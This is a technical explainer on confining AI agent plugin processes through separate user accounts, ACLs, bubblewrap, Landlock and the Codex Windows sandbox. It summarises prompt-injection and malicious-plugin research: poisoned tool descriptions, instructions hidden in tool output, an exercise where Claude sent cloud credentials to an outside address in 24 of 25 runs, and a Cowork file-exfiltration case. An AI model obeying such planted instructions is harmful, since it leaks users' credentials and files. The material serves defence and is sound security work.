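# Sandboxing plugin processes that run alongside AI agents: user accounts, file access and network access

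## What a plugin process is and what it can reach by default

Plugin sandboxing means running an AI agent's add-on programs with access to only the files, network connections and credentials they need. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The software that runs this loop on the user's machine is called the agent program, and examples include Claude Code, Codex and VS Code. Plugins extend an agent program, for instance with a code formatter or a link to an issue tracker, and many run as separate processes alongside it. By default, such a process has all the rights of the person who installed it.

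Least privilege is a long-standing rule in computer security that a program gets only the access its task requires. A sandbox is a set of limits on a process that the operating system, or a layer beneath the process, enforces regardless of what the code tries to do. Plenty of desktop software runs without either. This is riskier with agent plugins, because a model that reads untrusted text decides when to call them and with what arguments. Most plugins also come from developers the user doesn't know. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one plugin protocol had more than 16,000 public servers by August 2025, the vast majority from community developers.

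### Where plugin code runs

A plugin is a package that can hold both text and programs. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code plugin may contain skills (written instructions for the model), hooks (commands that the agent program runs at set moments), language servers (programs that analyse source code), monitors (commands that run in the background) and MCP servers. An MCP server is a process or remote service that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on 6 August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for skills and MCP server configurations. A skill can invoke a command, which can invoke a script, which can invoke an MCP server, but as Red Hat (2026) points out, the user agreed only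 to the installation.

Skills are text, so they have no process to confine. Executable plugin code runs in a process, which is sometimes the agent program itself. Letta Code, another coding agent, loads extensions called mods from a directory in the user's home. Letta's *Mods* describes them as fully trusted code with the same access as the program. A mod can rewrite a tool's arguments before the tool runs, or add to the rules that decide which calls go ahead. Because a mod shares the agent program's memory and identity, the operating system cannot tell them apart, so any limit on the mod also limits the whole agent.

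More often the agent program starts the plugin as a child process. Local MCP servers typically use the stdio transport, in which the agent program launches the server and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Command hooks and language servers are also child processes, though a hook usually exits after handling its event.

A plugin can also be a long-running local service. The user or a service manager starts it separately, and the agent program connects to it through a network port on the same machine or through a Unix socket, a communication endpoint that appears as a file. The service has the rights of whoever started it. Its open port is a risk because other local processes may be able to connect to it. Zhao and colleagues also describe servers that listen on every network interface, which lets anyone on the same network connect.

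Finally, a plugin can run on a remote machine. A remote plugin receives only what the agent sends it, but its operator can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* stresses this risk. A sandbox on the user's machine cannot restrict a remote plugin. The user's operating system can therefore confine a plugin separately from the agent only if the plugin is a child process or a local service, and the term "plugin process" covers both.

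### What a child process inherits

On Linux and macOS, a child process runs by default under the same user ID and groups as its parent, and the kernel checks these whenever the process tries to open a file. The child also receives environment variables, which are named text values that people commonly use to give programs API keys. The parent chooses which variables to pass, and the usual default is to pass all of them. The child may also inherit files that the parent has open, but accidental leaks are uncommon because most modern language runtimes mark their files to close when a new program starts. It shares the parent's network interfaces, routes and localhost. Pluto Security, a security vendor, describes local MCP servers as subprocesses that inherit the user's full local privileges.

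Restrictions pass down in the same way. If the agent program runs in a sandbox, its children start inside that sandbox too.

An unconfined plugin process can read every file that its user can read, including other projects, browser profiles, SSH keys, cloud credentials and the agent program's own login tokens. Because the process runs as that user, it can read even a private key that only its owner may open. Claude Code has a setting that strips credentials from the environment of all its subprocesses, but an unconfined process on Linux can ordinarily still read the starting environment of the same user's other processes through the /proc directory, and it can open the files where the keys are stored.

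Write access is more dangerous than read access because other programs run commands from some files or take settings from them. Anthropic's list of paths that Claude's sandboxed shell commands may not write to, even inside the project, is a fair guide to the dangerous ones. It includes shell startup files such as .bashrc, Git hooks and configuration, editor settings, and the agent program's own settings and MCP configuration. An unconfined plugin can write to all of these, so it can leave behind a command that another program runs with the user's full rights after the plugin has exited.

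A plugin process can contact any internet host, as well as services that can't be reached from the internet. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker might trick an MCP client into contacting such services, including databases and administration panels on localhost and the address 169.254.169.254, where software on a cloud machine can fetch that machine's credentials. A local plugin process can connect to them directly. If the user's account has access to the Docker socket, the plugin can also exceed the user's ordinary rights, because control of that socket amounts to control of the host.

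### What two ordinary plugins need

Plugins normally need much less access than this, as two invented examples show. Formatter rewrites code in the project directory, which holds the user's work and which the agent and some plugins share. Tracker reads the project directory, keeps its own data in a state directory and connects to one web service, api.tracker.example.

| | Formatter needs | Tracker needs | Either gets if unconfined |
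|---|---|---|---|
| Project directory | Read and write | Read | Read and write |
| Own state directory | None | Read and write | Read and write, including other plugins' state |
| Rest of the home directory | None | None | Read and write |
| Network | None | api.tracker.example | Any host, the local network, localhost |
| Credentials | None | One token for its tracker account | Every key and token the user can read |

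Both also need to read their own program files and some system libraries. If they had only the access in the table, a hijacked Formatter could damage the project but would have no network connection for leaking it, while a hijacked Tracker could leak the project but could not plant code in it.

### Current defaults

Claude Code applies none of these limits to plugins by default. It has a sandbox, which is off until the user turns it on, but the sandbox covers only the shell commands that Claude runs and any processes those commands start. Command hooks, local MCP servers, plugin monitors and language servers are outside the sandbox, and Anthropic says they "run with your full access". Turning on the sandbox therefore does not restrict Formatter.

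According to Anthropic's comparison of isolation options, running the whole agent program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime also confines its plugins. But the plugins and the agent then share the same limits. Claude Code has to reach Anthropic's servers and write its own configuration, so Formatter could do both too. Restricting a plugin further requires a control specific to it, such as a separate user account or the sandbox settings that VS Code offers for individual MCP servers.

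Anthropic's experience with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, shows why vendors hesitate to sandbox plugins. Cowork at first ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved them to the host because, its engineers write, servers inside the machine were harder to audit, had dependencies that broke when the machine updated, and could not work with local processes such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install, and administrators decide which ones to enable. The complaints are fair, because a sandboxed plugin that needs a local database needs a deliberate opening to it, and somebody has to maintain that opening.

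The Model Context Protocol adds no protection at this point. Its *Security Policy* states that a malicious server can execute arbitrary code as soon as the client runs it, and that the client fully controls the server it started. Under the policy, it is not a vulnerability if one side of a stdio connection can merely crash or hang the other, though a sandbox escape remains in scope. The "SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox," so whoever deploys a server with reduced rights is responsible for isolating it.

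The Model Context Protocol maintainers' best-practice guidance recommends sandboxing local servers but does not require it. A client that sets up local servers with one click must show the user the exact command and get approval, but it only "should" run that command in a sandbox with minimal default privileges. The guidance also recommends stdio for local servers because it lets only the client reach the server. This protects the server from other programs on the machine but does not limit the server's access to the user's files.

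### How a plugin comes to do harm

A plugin process may do damage because its developer intended it, because a flaw or a tampered update made a legitimate plugin harmful, or because a manipulated agent misused a tool that works as designed.

Zhao and colleagues tested deliberately malicious MCP servers. They sorted the attacks such a server can make into twelve categories, based on which part of the server carries the attack, and built one working server for each category. They installed the servers locally in three agent programs (Claude Desktop, Cursor and one they built on the open-source fast-agent framework) and used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most categories, they ran 15 trials with each combination of program and model, each in a new conversation.

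Five of the servers carried out their attacks through their code or launch settings, and all five succeeded in every trial. One had a launch command that exposed the host's entire file system to a container. Attacks that misled the model succeeded less consistently. A poisoned tool description worked in 89.3% of trials on average but never with GPT-4o in Cursor, and the researchers attributed most of that difference to Cursor's system prompt. Instructions hidden in data from the server worked 67.8% of the time.

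The 100% scores mostly reflect the absence of a barrier, since code that runs with the user's rights does what its developer wrote unless something blocks it. They probably hold with newer models too, because a local server's startup code runs before the model or the user has done anything. The results for misleading text come from 2025 models and may well differ today.

Scanning plugins before use missed many malicious ones. The researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten per category, and ran two open-source scanners on them. One, mcp-scan, detected four. It also has to launch a server to examine it, so any malicious startup code runs before the check. The other, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to inspect the source code. It caught all ten servers with malicious startup code but only two of the ten with harmful tool output. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost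 about $0.50. Scanning source code this way seems worthwhile as a filter, but a plugin it misses still runs with the user's full rights.

Even a plugin written in good faith can have bugs. A formatter that mishandles a path, for example, can overwrite the wrong files. A plugin's code may also change after a user inspects it, because a launch configuration can fetch the newest release at every start. The usual safeguard is to pin the plugin to a reviewed version, but AIR's September 2026 disclosure, *Plugin4Shell*, showed that four major coding agents could install substituted code while the pin still appeared intact. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by 21 September, while GitHub Copilot had no fix and Google planned none for the Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. AIR sells plugin security products and has an interest in raising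 alarm, but the patches from Anthropic and OpenAI support its central finding.

The manipulated agent is the least familiar of these causes. Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers demonstrated attacks, including prompt injection, on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. All three vendors released mitigations for them. Models have become better at resisting. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. But resistance depends heavily on how the instruction reaches the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that hid, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent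 them in 24 of 25 runs. The model had little reason to treat the instruction as an attack because it came from the user.

Such an agent can misuse a plugin that has no flaws. If Formatter accepts any path as an argument, the agent can point it at a file elsewhere in the home directory, and Formatter will rewrite that file as it would source code. If Formatter is confined to the project directory, the operating system returns an error instead. The same limit applies if Formatter is malicious or buggy, because the kernel checks what a process attempts, regardless of the reason.

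### Harm through permitted channels

A plugin can do harm through channels it needs in order to work. Every tool returns text to the agent, and the agent may act on it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, harmful tool output succeeded in every trial; the agent programs put results into the model's context unfiltered. In one of their examples, a memo tool does its job but adds an instruction to email the memo to an outside address. Even with no network access, Formatter could leak a file this way by getting the agent to send it with another tool.

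This can happen even with a trustworthy plugin. For example, a GitHub connector can load a README file that an attacker has poisoned. Anthropic inspects tool results before they enter the model's context, but acknowledges that this adds delay and is not a perfect defence. Approval prompts and tight limits on the agent's other tools can reduce what a successful injection achieves, but the agent program has to provide these controls because a sandbox around Formatter does not.

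The other gap is misuse of a remote account. Tracker legitimately holds a token for api.tracker.example, and anyone who controls Tracker can do whatever the token allows. A control that checks only destinations can't distinguish deleting every ticket from closing one. Anthropic had a related problem in Cowork, when hidden instructions in a workspace file led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account through an address that Cowork has to be able to reach. For Tracker, much of the remedy lies with the web service, which can limit what the token permits. An attacker can do far less with a token that can read and comment on one project's tickets than with one that can administer the whole account.

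## Giving each plugin its own user account and few privileges

An operating system checks permissions against an identity called a principal, usually a user account. While Formatter and Tracker share the user's account, the system cannot treat them differently from the user's editor or browser. If each plugin has its own account, neither can access the user's private files and running programs, and their code doesn't have to change. In an introduction to service sandboxing, Red Hat calls user accounts the oldest and possibly the most useful way to separate privileges, and notes that Android gives every application one. Desktop Linux doesn't do this for plugins, so someone has to create the accounts, share the project between them and make each plugin start under the right one.

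### How Unix checks access to a file

On Unix systems, which include Linux and macOS, every account has a numeric user ID and belongs to one or more numbered groups. A file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits: read, write and execute for each of the owner, the group and everyone else. People write these as three digits, each the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. If a file has mode 640, its owner can read and write it, members of its group can only read it, and everyone else has no access.

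The kernel uses only one of the three sets of permission bits. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, it uses the owner's bits if the process's user ID matches the owner, the group's bits if one of the process's groups matches, and the remaining set otherwise. An owner without the write bit therefore cannot write even if the group can.

The execute bit on a directory grants search permission, which lets a process reach the files and directories inside. The kernel checks this permission for every directory along a path, so a home directory with mode 700 shuts other accounts out of everything below it, including files that anyone could otherwise read. Write permission on a directory lets a process create, rename and delete entries there, usually regardless of who owns them.

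### What programs under one account can do to each other

Two processes with the same user ID both count as the owner of that user's files, so mode 600 doesn't stop either from reading or changing the other's files. Each can also send the other signals, so a hijacked Formatter could kill or pause Tracker or the agent program.

A process may also attach to another as a debugger, using a system call named ptrace, and then read and change its memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page gives the example of an attacker who has compromised a chat program and goes on to take credentials from the same user's browser or SSH sessions. Yama is an optional kernel module that restricts this through a setting with four values:

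| Value | Who may attach to a process |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process with the same user ID, unless the target has opted out or started with special privileges |
| 1 | Only its ancestors, or a debugger that the target has named |
| 2 | Only a process with the administrative capability CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 3 | Nobody, until the machine restarts |

On systems with Yama, `ptrace_scope` is 1 by default. With this setting, the agent program can attach to a plugin it started, but the plugin cannot attach to the agent program.

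Even Yama's strictest setting does not stop a plugin from reading API keys in the agent program's environment variables. Linux has separate checks for reading information about a process and for attaching to it. *Documenting ptrace access mode checking*, a mailing-list post, places environment variables under the read check, and Yama restricts only attaching, according to the manual page *ptrace(2)*. A program can block both kinds of access by marking itself as off limits, as the SSH key agent does, but many programs don't.

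With separate accounts, the kernel refuses both kinds of access, because the caller's user and group IDs must match the target's. It also blocks signals and access to private files. Formatter can still read anything that every account can read. This ordinarily includes the command lines of all running processes, so nobody should pass a token as a command-line argument. A separate account doesn't restrict network access by itself, but a firewall rule can match on it.

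### Sharing a project between accounts

Suppose the developer's account, dev, has user ID 1000. Formatter's account has user ID 2001 and Tracker's has 2002, and neither has a password. A group named proj, with group ID 3000, contains dev and Formatter's account but not Tracker's. The project is in /srv/work/app because the developer's home directory has mode 700, which would block both plugins. Granting them search permission on the home directory would work too, but they could then read any file there that all accounts can read and that has a guessable name, such as .bashrc.

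The ordinary file permission bits distinguish only the owner, one group and everyone else, which isn't enough here. An access-control list (ACL) adds entries for particular users or groups.

| Path | Owner | Group | Mode | Extra ACL entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /srv/work/app and its subdirectories | 1000 | 3000 | 2770 | User 2002: read and search |
| Ordinary files in the project | 1000 | 3000 | 660 | User 2002: read |
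| /var/lib/formatter | 2001 | 2001 | 700 | None |
| /var/lib/tracker | 2002 | 2002 | 700 | None |

Formatter keeps no state, but many tools fail if they can't write a cache to their home directory, so it gets a private one. An administrator can set up the project's permissions on Linux with four commands:

```
chown -R dev:proj /srv/work/app
chmod -R u=rwX,g=rwX,o= /srv/work/app
find /srv/work/app -type d -exec chmod g+s {} +
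setfacl -R -m u:2002:rX,d:u:2002:rX /srv/work/app
```

The capital X grants execute permission only on directories and on files that are already executable. The entry that begins with "d:" is a default that new files inherit.

When Formatter opens main.py for writing, the kernel finds that Formatter doesn't own the file and that no ACL entry names it. The kernel then checks Formatter's groups, finds 3000 and allows the write. When Tracker tries to write to main.py, the kernel denies the write because Tracker's ACL entry (user 2002) permits only reading. It would do so even if someone had added Tracker to proj by mistake, because an entry for a named user takes precedence over groups. Neither plugin can enter the other's state directory.

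An ACL also has a mask, which caps the permissions of every group and every named user. The middle digit of the file's mode is this mask, so if the developer runs `chmod 600` on a project file, both plugins lose access to it even though their entries are still in the list.

#### Files that a plugin creates

A new file belongs to the account that created it. If Formatter creates helper.py, the owner is 2001, and the file's group would normally be Formatter's own, which the developer is not in. The leading 2 in mode 2770 is the set-group-ID bit, which makes new files take the directory's group instead. New subdirectories inherit the bit.

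A program that creates a file requests a mode, commonly 666, and the umask, a setting of each process, removes bits from it. With the common umask of 022 the result is 644, so the developer could read helper.py but not edit it. With 007 the result is 660, which lets the developer edit the file, but every program that writes to the project would then need that umask. Default ACL entries on the directory are more reliable because Linux then ignores the umask and gives each new file the inherited entries, limited by the mode the program requested.

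That limit can lock the developer out of their own source code. Many formatters write to a temporary file and rename it over the original, so that a crash doesn't leave a half-written file. The usual library function for temporary files requests mode 600, which sets the ACL mask to no permissions. After the rename, main.py belongs to account 2001 and the developer can't open it. Formatter can prevent the lockout by copying the original file's mode to the temporary file before the rename, but the developer still loses ownership of the file and can't change its mode. If Formatter writes to the existing file instead, the owner stays the same.

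Two smaller problems are common. A file moved into the project from elsewhere on the same disk keeps its old group and permissions. By default, Git won't work in a repository that another account owns, so if Tracker runs git to read the project's history, its account needs a setting that marks the directory as safe.

#### Protecting .git

A hijacked Formatter with write access to the whole project could plant a command in .git/hooks that would run outside Formatter's own account at the next commit. Making .git read-only for the group would not prevent this, because a process that can write to the parent directory can rename .git and put another directory in its place.

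Formatter is safer with write access only to the subdirectories it formats, such as src and tests, and read access to the top level. Then it can't change .git or the top-level build configuration. But permissions can't make a malicious program harmless if it can write to source code, because the developer will eventually run that code.

### Starting a plugin under another account

An ordinary agent program can't start Formatter as user 2001. Switching to another account takes a privilege that ordinary programs lack, since any program that had it could become root, the administrator account. Red Hat calls this a paradox, because a program needs privileges to take privileges away. A program with more privileges than the agent program must therefore make the switch.

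For a plugin that uses the stdio transport, the simplest choice is sudo, a standard tool that runs commands as another user. An administrator can add one line to its configuration:

```
dev ALL=(formatter) NOPASSWD: /opt/formatter/bin/formatter ""
```

The developer's account can now run this one program, without arguments, as Formatter's account. In the agent program's settings, the plugin's command becomes `sudo -n -u formatter /opt/formatter/bin/formatter`, and messages still pass over standard input and output. The rule should never allow an interpreter such as Python to run with any arguments the caller chooses, because any program running as dev could then run its own code as Formatter. Root should own the plugin's program files so that neither the developer's other programs nor Formatter itself can replace them.

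A service manager suits a long-running plugin such as Tracker. On most Linux distributions the service manager is systemd, which already runs as root and can start each service under the account named in its configuration or under a temporary account it creates. The agent program then connects to Tracker through a socket. Tracker inherits nothing from the agent program because systemd is its parent process.

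The remaining choice is to write a small privileged launcher. It has to set the plugin's supplementary groups first, then its main group and then its user ID, because it loses the right to change groups when it gives up root. If it doesn't set the supplementary groups, the plugin inherits the launcher's, and some of root's groups give access to many files. Since sudo and systemd handle this correctly, writing a launcher makes sense mainly for a vendor that has to support many machines.

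The agent program also loses the ability to kill a plugin that hangs. An MCP client normally stops a stdio server by closing its input and sends a signal only if the server doesn't exit. That signal fails when the server runs under a different account, so a service manager or the launcher has to enforce a time limit.

### Why a user namespace is not a separate account

A Linux namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as files, network or users. Many Linux systems let ordinary users create a user namespace, in which processes have a different set of user IDs. Without privileged help, however, the developer can map only their own user ID into the namespace, so the plugin doesn't get a separate account. The plugin may appear inside as root or as user 5000, but the kernel still treats it as the developer when it opens one of the developer's files. It can read the developer's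 SSH key unless something else hides the key, and two plugins in two such namespaces can overwrite each other's state.

Under the rules in *ptrace(2)*, a plugin inside a user namespace cannot attach to the developer's programs outside it or read their environments. But the namespace also weakens the plugin's protection from outside processes. An outside process with the same user ID as the namespace's creator has every capability inside, so Yama's settings 1 and 2 no longer stop it from attaching to the plugin. If Tracker runs in such a namespace while Formatter runs unconfined as the developer, Formatter can read the token in Tracker's memory.

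According to OpenAI's Windows documentation, Codex uses bubblewrap, a tool that builds namespaces, for its Linux sandbox. This kind of sandbox protects files by controlling which ones are visible and writable. Container engines can also map a plugin to a different user ID on the host, which does provide user separation.

### Removing the remaining privileges

A plugin should not run as root. Linux divides root's power into capabilities, and a process can hold some without the others. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses file permission checks almost entirely, while CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a process read any file and search any directory. Granting either one to fix a "permission denied" error undoes the protection that separate accounts and file modes provide. Neither Formatter nor Tracker needs any capabilities, so a launcher can drop them all, including from the set that limits which ones the plugin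 could acquire later.

A process under an ordinary account normally starts without capabilities but may gain them by running a program that carries extra rights. One such program is sudo, which has the set-user-ID bit and therefore runs as its owner, root, no matter who starts it. A flaw in any such program could let a plugin run as root.

The no-new-privileges flag blocks this route. Once a process has set it, the programs it starts gain no privileges from set-user-ID bits or from capabilities attached to files. Child processes inherit the flag, and no process can clear it. The flag doesn't affect requests to a privileged service that is already running, so a plugin with access to the Docker socket could still take over the host. If the agent program runs in a sandbox that sets the flag, sudo can't switch to the plugin's account, so a service manager outside the sandbox has to start the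 plugin.

Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. A launcher installs a small filter, and the kernel uses it at each call to decide whether to allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Formatter needs to open and write files, but not to mount file systems, load kernel modules or trace other processes. Refusing such calls makes it harder to exploit kernel bugs. An unprivileged process must set no-new-privileges before installing a filter.

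Seccomp can't replace file permissions, because a filter can check only the numbers passed with a system call. A file's path is passed as a memory address, so the filter can't distinguish main.py from an SSH key. Filters that permit only a fixed list of calls can also break programs after an update. In 2021 the standard C library on Linux began using a newer call to create threads. Older Docker releases rejected that call with an error the library wasn't written to handle, so programs failed to start threads.

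Red Hat argues that writing a useful sandbox requires understanding what the program needs, so the program's developers or maintainers are best placed to write it. This advice is awkward for plugins because the developer may be the attacker. A developer's list of required privileges is a good starting point, but the user or an administrator should decide which ones to grant.

The launcher also controls which open files and environment variables the plugin inherits. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, and does not check them again at each read. If the agent program leaves its login-token file open when it starts Formatter, Formatter can read the token whatever account it runs under. The launcher should therefore close everything except standard input, output and error, as sudo does by default. It should also start with an empty environment and add only what the plugin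 needs, such as the home directory, the search path for programs and the language. Tracker's token is safer in a file that only account 2002 can read than in an environment variable, which Tracker would by default pass on to every program it runs.

### Codex on Windows

OpenAI built a sandbox for its coding agent Codex on Windows and found that the sandbox could not block network access properly without separate user accounts. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025, so users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run them all without restriction. The team wanted to let commands read almost any file but write only in the project, and to block internet access unless the user allowed it.

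#### The rejected options

The engineers considered three existing Windows features. One of them, AppContainer, is a strong sandbox for applications whose needs are known in advance. Codex's needs can't be listed in advance, because it runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else a task calls for. This objection is weaker for plugins like Formatter, whose needs are narrow and known.

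Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's own tools, so using Windows Sandbox would have required setting up the virtual machine each time and building a bridge to it. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

The third candidate was integrity levels, labels such as low, medium and high that Windows puts on processes and files. A process can't write to a file with a higher label than its own. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and labelled the project's files low as well, but then every low-integrity process on the machine could have written to the project.

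#### Limiting writes without an administrator

OpenAI's first prototype needed no administrator rights. Windows access-control lists identify users and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and Windows also allows synthetic SIDs that belong to no real user. The team created one called sandbox-write and gave it write access to the working directory and any other folders the user had configured. They denied it write access to .git, .codex and .agents inside the working directory.

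Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a Windows process's identity and privileges, and a write-restricted token also carries an additional list of SIDs. A write succeeds only if both the user's account and at least one SID on the list have permission. The list contained sandbox-write, Everyone (the group that covers all users), and the SID of the current login session. A command could write to the project, where both the user and sandbox-write had permission, but not to the user's documents, where only the user did. Reads needed only the user's permission.

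#### Why network access needed two accounts

Blocking the network was harder, because changing Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights. The prototype instead set environment variables that sent web traffic to a local port where nothing was listening. It also made Git's SSH command fail immediately and placed dummy versions of the SSH tools ahead of the real ones in the search path. This stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables or open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the block "advisory" and says it was not designed to withstand hostile code. Many harmless programs would also have bypassed it because they do their own networking.

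The engineers then looked for a firewall rule that would cover only the sandboxed commands. Windows Firewall can't match a SID on a token's restricted list, so a rule couldn't target sandbox-write. A rule for the user's account would have cut off the user's other programs too. Blocking codex.exe would not have affected the Git or Python processes it started, and blocking python.exe would have blocked Python everywhere. Rules for particular ports or addresses were also unsuitable, because the engineers wanted to block all outbound traffic from one group of processes.

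The commands therefore needed their own user identity. OpenAI dropped its goal of avoiding administrator rights and had the setup program create two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account but doesn't apply to the online one. Commands under both accounts still run with write-restricted tokens, so the limits on writing remain.

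Codex runs as the ordinary user. It could create a restricted token for a sandbox account, but it could not reliably start a process with that token on Windows. Codex now uses the sandbox account's stored credentials to start a separate program, a small runner, under that account. The runner creates a restricted version of its own token and uses it to launch the command. Setup encrypts the credentials and stores them where the sandbox accounts can't read them.

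#### Costs and gaps

The stronger sandbox needs an administrator's approval at setup. Company policy may forbid new local accounts, firewall changes or the type of login that the sandbox accounts use. OpenAI keeps the earlier design as a fallback for these machines, and Codex may switch to it when setup fails. The fallback still restricts file writes, but its network block is only advisory.

Changing access-control lists can be slow on a large project, and a later policy change may mean doing it again. Windows permissions that were already too loose also weaken the sandbox. Codex warns about folders that the Everyone group can write to, because Everyone is on the restricted list, so those folders pass both halves of the write check.

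Without extra permissions, the new accounts couldn't read the user's profile folder, where most personal files are, so setup gives them read access to it and to the Windows and program folders. At first, this could include SSH keys. A February 2026 change to *windows-sandbox-rs*, the sandbox's source code, excluded the .ssh folder and a few others after OpenSSH reported that other users could read the keys. OpenAI chose broad access so that developer tools would work, but this choice removes much of the privacy that a separate account normally provides. A command running under the online account could read most of the user's files and send them anywhere.

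The sandbox accounts also need a channel for exchanging data with Codex. According to Cymulate's *OpenAI Codex CLI Named Pipe Vulnerability*, that channel was open to every local account until OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in April 2026.

#### Using the design for plugins

This sandbox is for commands that the agent runs, but the design carries over to plugins. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of sandboxing an MCP server with the `codex sandbox` command. In a plugin version, Formatter would run under an offline account and Tracker under an online one. With more plugins, two accounts would not be enough, because all the offline plugins would share an account and could read each other's state. Each plugin should have its own account, with read access to the project and its own files instead of the whole profile.

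Windows developers may no longer have to build all of this themselves. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft made its execution containers for AI agents generally available in October 2026, after OpenAI had designed its own sandbox. Agents have to integrate with the containers to use them, so installing the containers does not by itself confine a user's existing plugins.

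## Limiting a plugin to its own files and the project

A separate account keeps Formatter out of the developer's private files, but every account on a Unix system can read much of the rest of the disk. That includes most of /etc, the installed software, any home directory or project whose owner left it readable to others, and many files that other programs leave in /tmp. Formatter's account also belongs to the group proj, so it can write to every project that uses the group, even while the developer is working on only one. *Admin Hardening Options*, a guide to sandboxing coding agents on shared research computers, therefore suggests using separate accounts to protect credentials and adding a sandbox to limit each session to one project.

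Accounts also need an administrator. Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025) gives the example of Firefox, which runs third-party copy-protection plugins and shouldn't give them the user's whole home directory. Tools for switching accounts are made for administrators, so they don't help the developers of a program like Firefox. On many systems, an ordinary program can apply the file limits described below to the processes it starts.

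The policy for the two example plugins is short:

| | Formatter | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Its own program files and the system libraries | Read and run | Read and run |
| State directory | None | Read and write |
| Project directory | Read everything, write to src and tests | Read |
| Temporary files | Private directory | Private directory |
| Everything else | Absent | Absent |

"Absent" is stronger than "unreadable", because file names alone can reveal which customers or services a developer works with.

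### Building a new file tree

On Linux, a mount attaches a file system or directory somewhere in the file tree. A mount namespace gives a process its own set of mounts, so a launcher can build a tree that contains only what the plugin needs. It does this with bind mounts, which make an existing directory visible at a chosen place, either read-only or writable.

The tool bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, does this work without root. It creates a user namespace and a mount namespace, starts with an empty file tree, adds the mounts in the order given, detaches the old tree and runs the plugin. This command starts Formatter:

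```
bwrap --unshare-all --die-with-parent --new-session --clearenv \
  --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /tmp \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --ro-bind /opt/formatter /opt/formatter \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /srv/work/app /srv/work/app \
  --bind /srv/work/app/src /srv/work/app/src \
  --bind /srv/work/app/tests /srv/work/app/tests \
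  --chdir /srv/work/app \
  /opt/formatter/bin/formatter
```

If Formatter tries to open /home/dev/.ssh, the attempt fails because that directory doesn't exist inside the sandbox. Formatter can read the whole project but can write only to src, tests and its private /tmp, which disappears when Formatter exits. The first option also gives Formatter a separate process list and blocks its network access.

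A bind mount doesn't grant permissions, so Formatter's account still needs the group and access-control entries from the previous section. If sudo switches the account, it has to run before bubblewrap, because bubblewrap sets the no-new-privileges flag, which stops sudo from gaining privileges. The simplest arrangement is to put the bubblewrap command in a script that root owns and name that script in the sudo rule.

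For Tracker, the launcher would leave out the two writable project directories and add /var/lib/tracker as writable. Tracker also needs the system's certificates and name-server settings from /etc, and adding only those files is better than adding all of /etc. If the project contains a file of secrets, such as .env, the launcher can mount an empty file over it. Systemd services and containers build their file trees from the same kind of mounts.

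#### Common problems with bind mounts

The order of mounts matters because a later mount hides whatever lies beneath it. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a sandboxing system for coding agents that mounted a private /tmp after the agent's workspace. The workspace was inside /tmp, so the new mount hid it, and the Linux security tests for file tampering and credential theft then passed without testing anything. Tests should therefore also check that the plugin can still do its job.

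Programs may also fail when they move files. The kernel doesn't allow a program to rename a file from one mount to another, even if both are on the same disk, so Formatter can't rename a file from src into tests. Many programs copy the file instead, but some just report an error.

Ubuntu 24.04 blocks bubblewrap by default because its AppArmor security module stops ordinary programs from using the user namespaces that bubblewrap needs. An administrator can add an AppArmor profile that allows only `bwrap` to use them, which is better than lifting the restriction for every program.

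### Checking each access against rules

The other approach leaves the file tree as it is and has the kernel check each attempted access against a list of rules. Linux does this with Landlock and macOS with Seatbelt.

#### Landlock

Landlock lets a process restrict itself and everything it later starts, without root. A launcher for Formatter would take four steps:

1. It creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of access that the ruleset handles, such as reading files, writing to them and deleting them. The kernel will deny every listed kind unless a rule allows it.
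2. It opens each directory Formatter needs and adds a rule saying what Formatter may do there and in everything below.
3. It sets the no-new-privileges flag and applies the ruleset to itself.
4. It runs Formatter, which inherits the restrictions. Formatter can add further restrictions but can't remove any.

When Formatter opens src/main.py for writing, the kernel looks for rules on that file and on each directory above it. The launcher's rule on src allows the write. The kernel finds no rule for a file in the developer's home directory, so it returns an error. The rules apply to the directories themselves, not to their names, because the launcher opened the directories when it made the rules.

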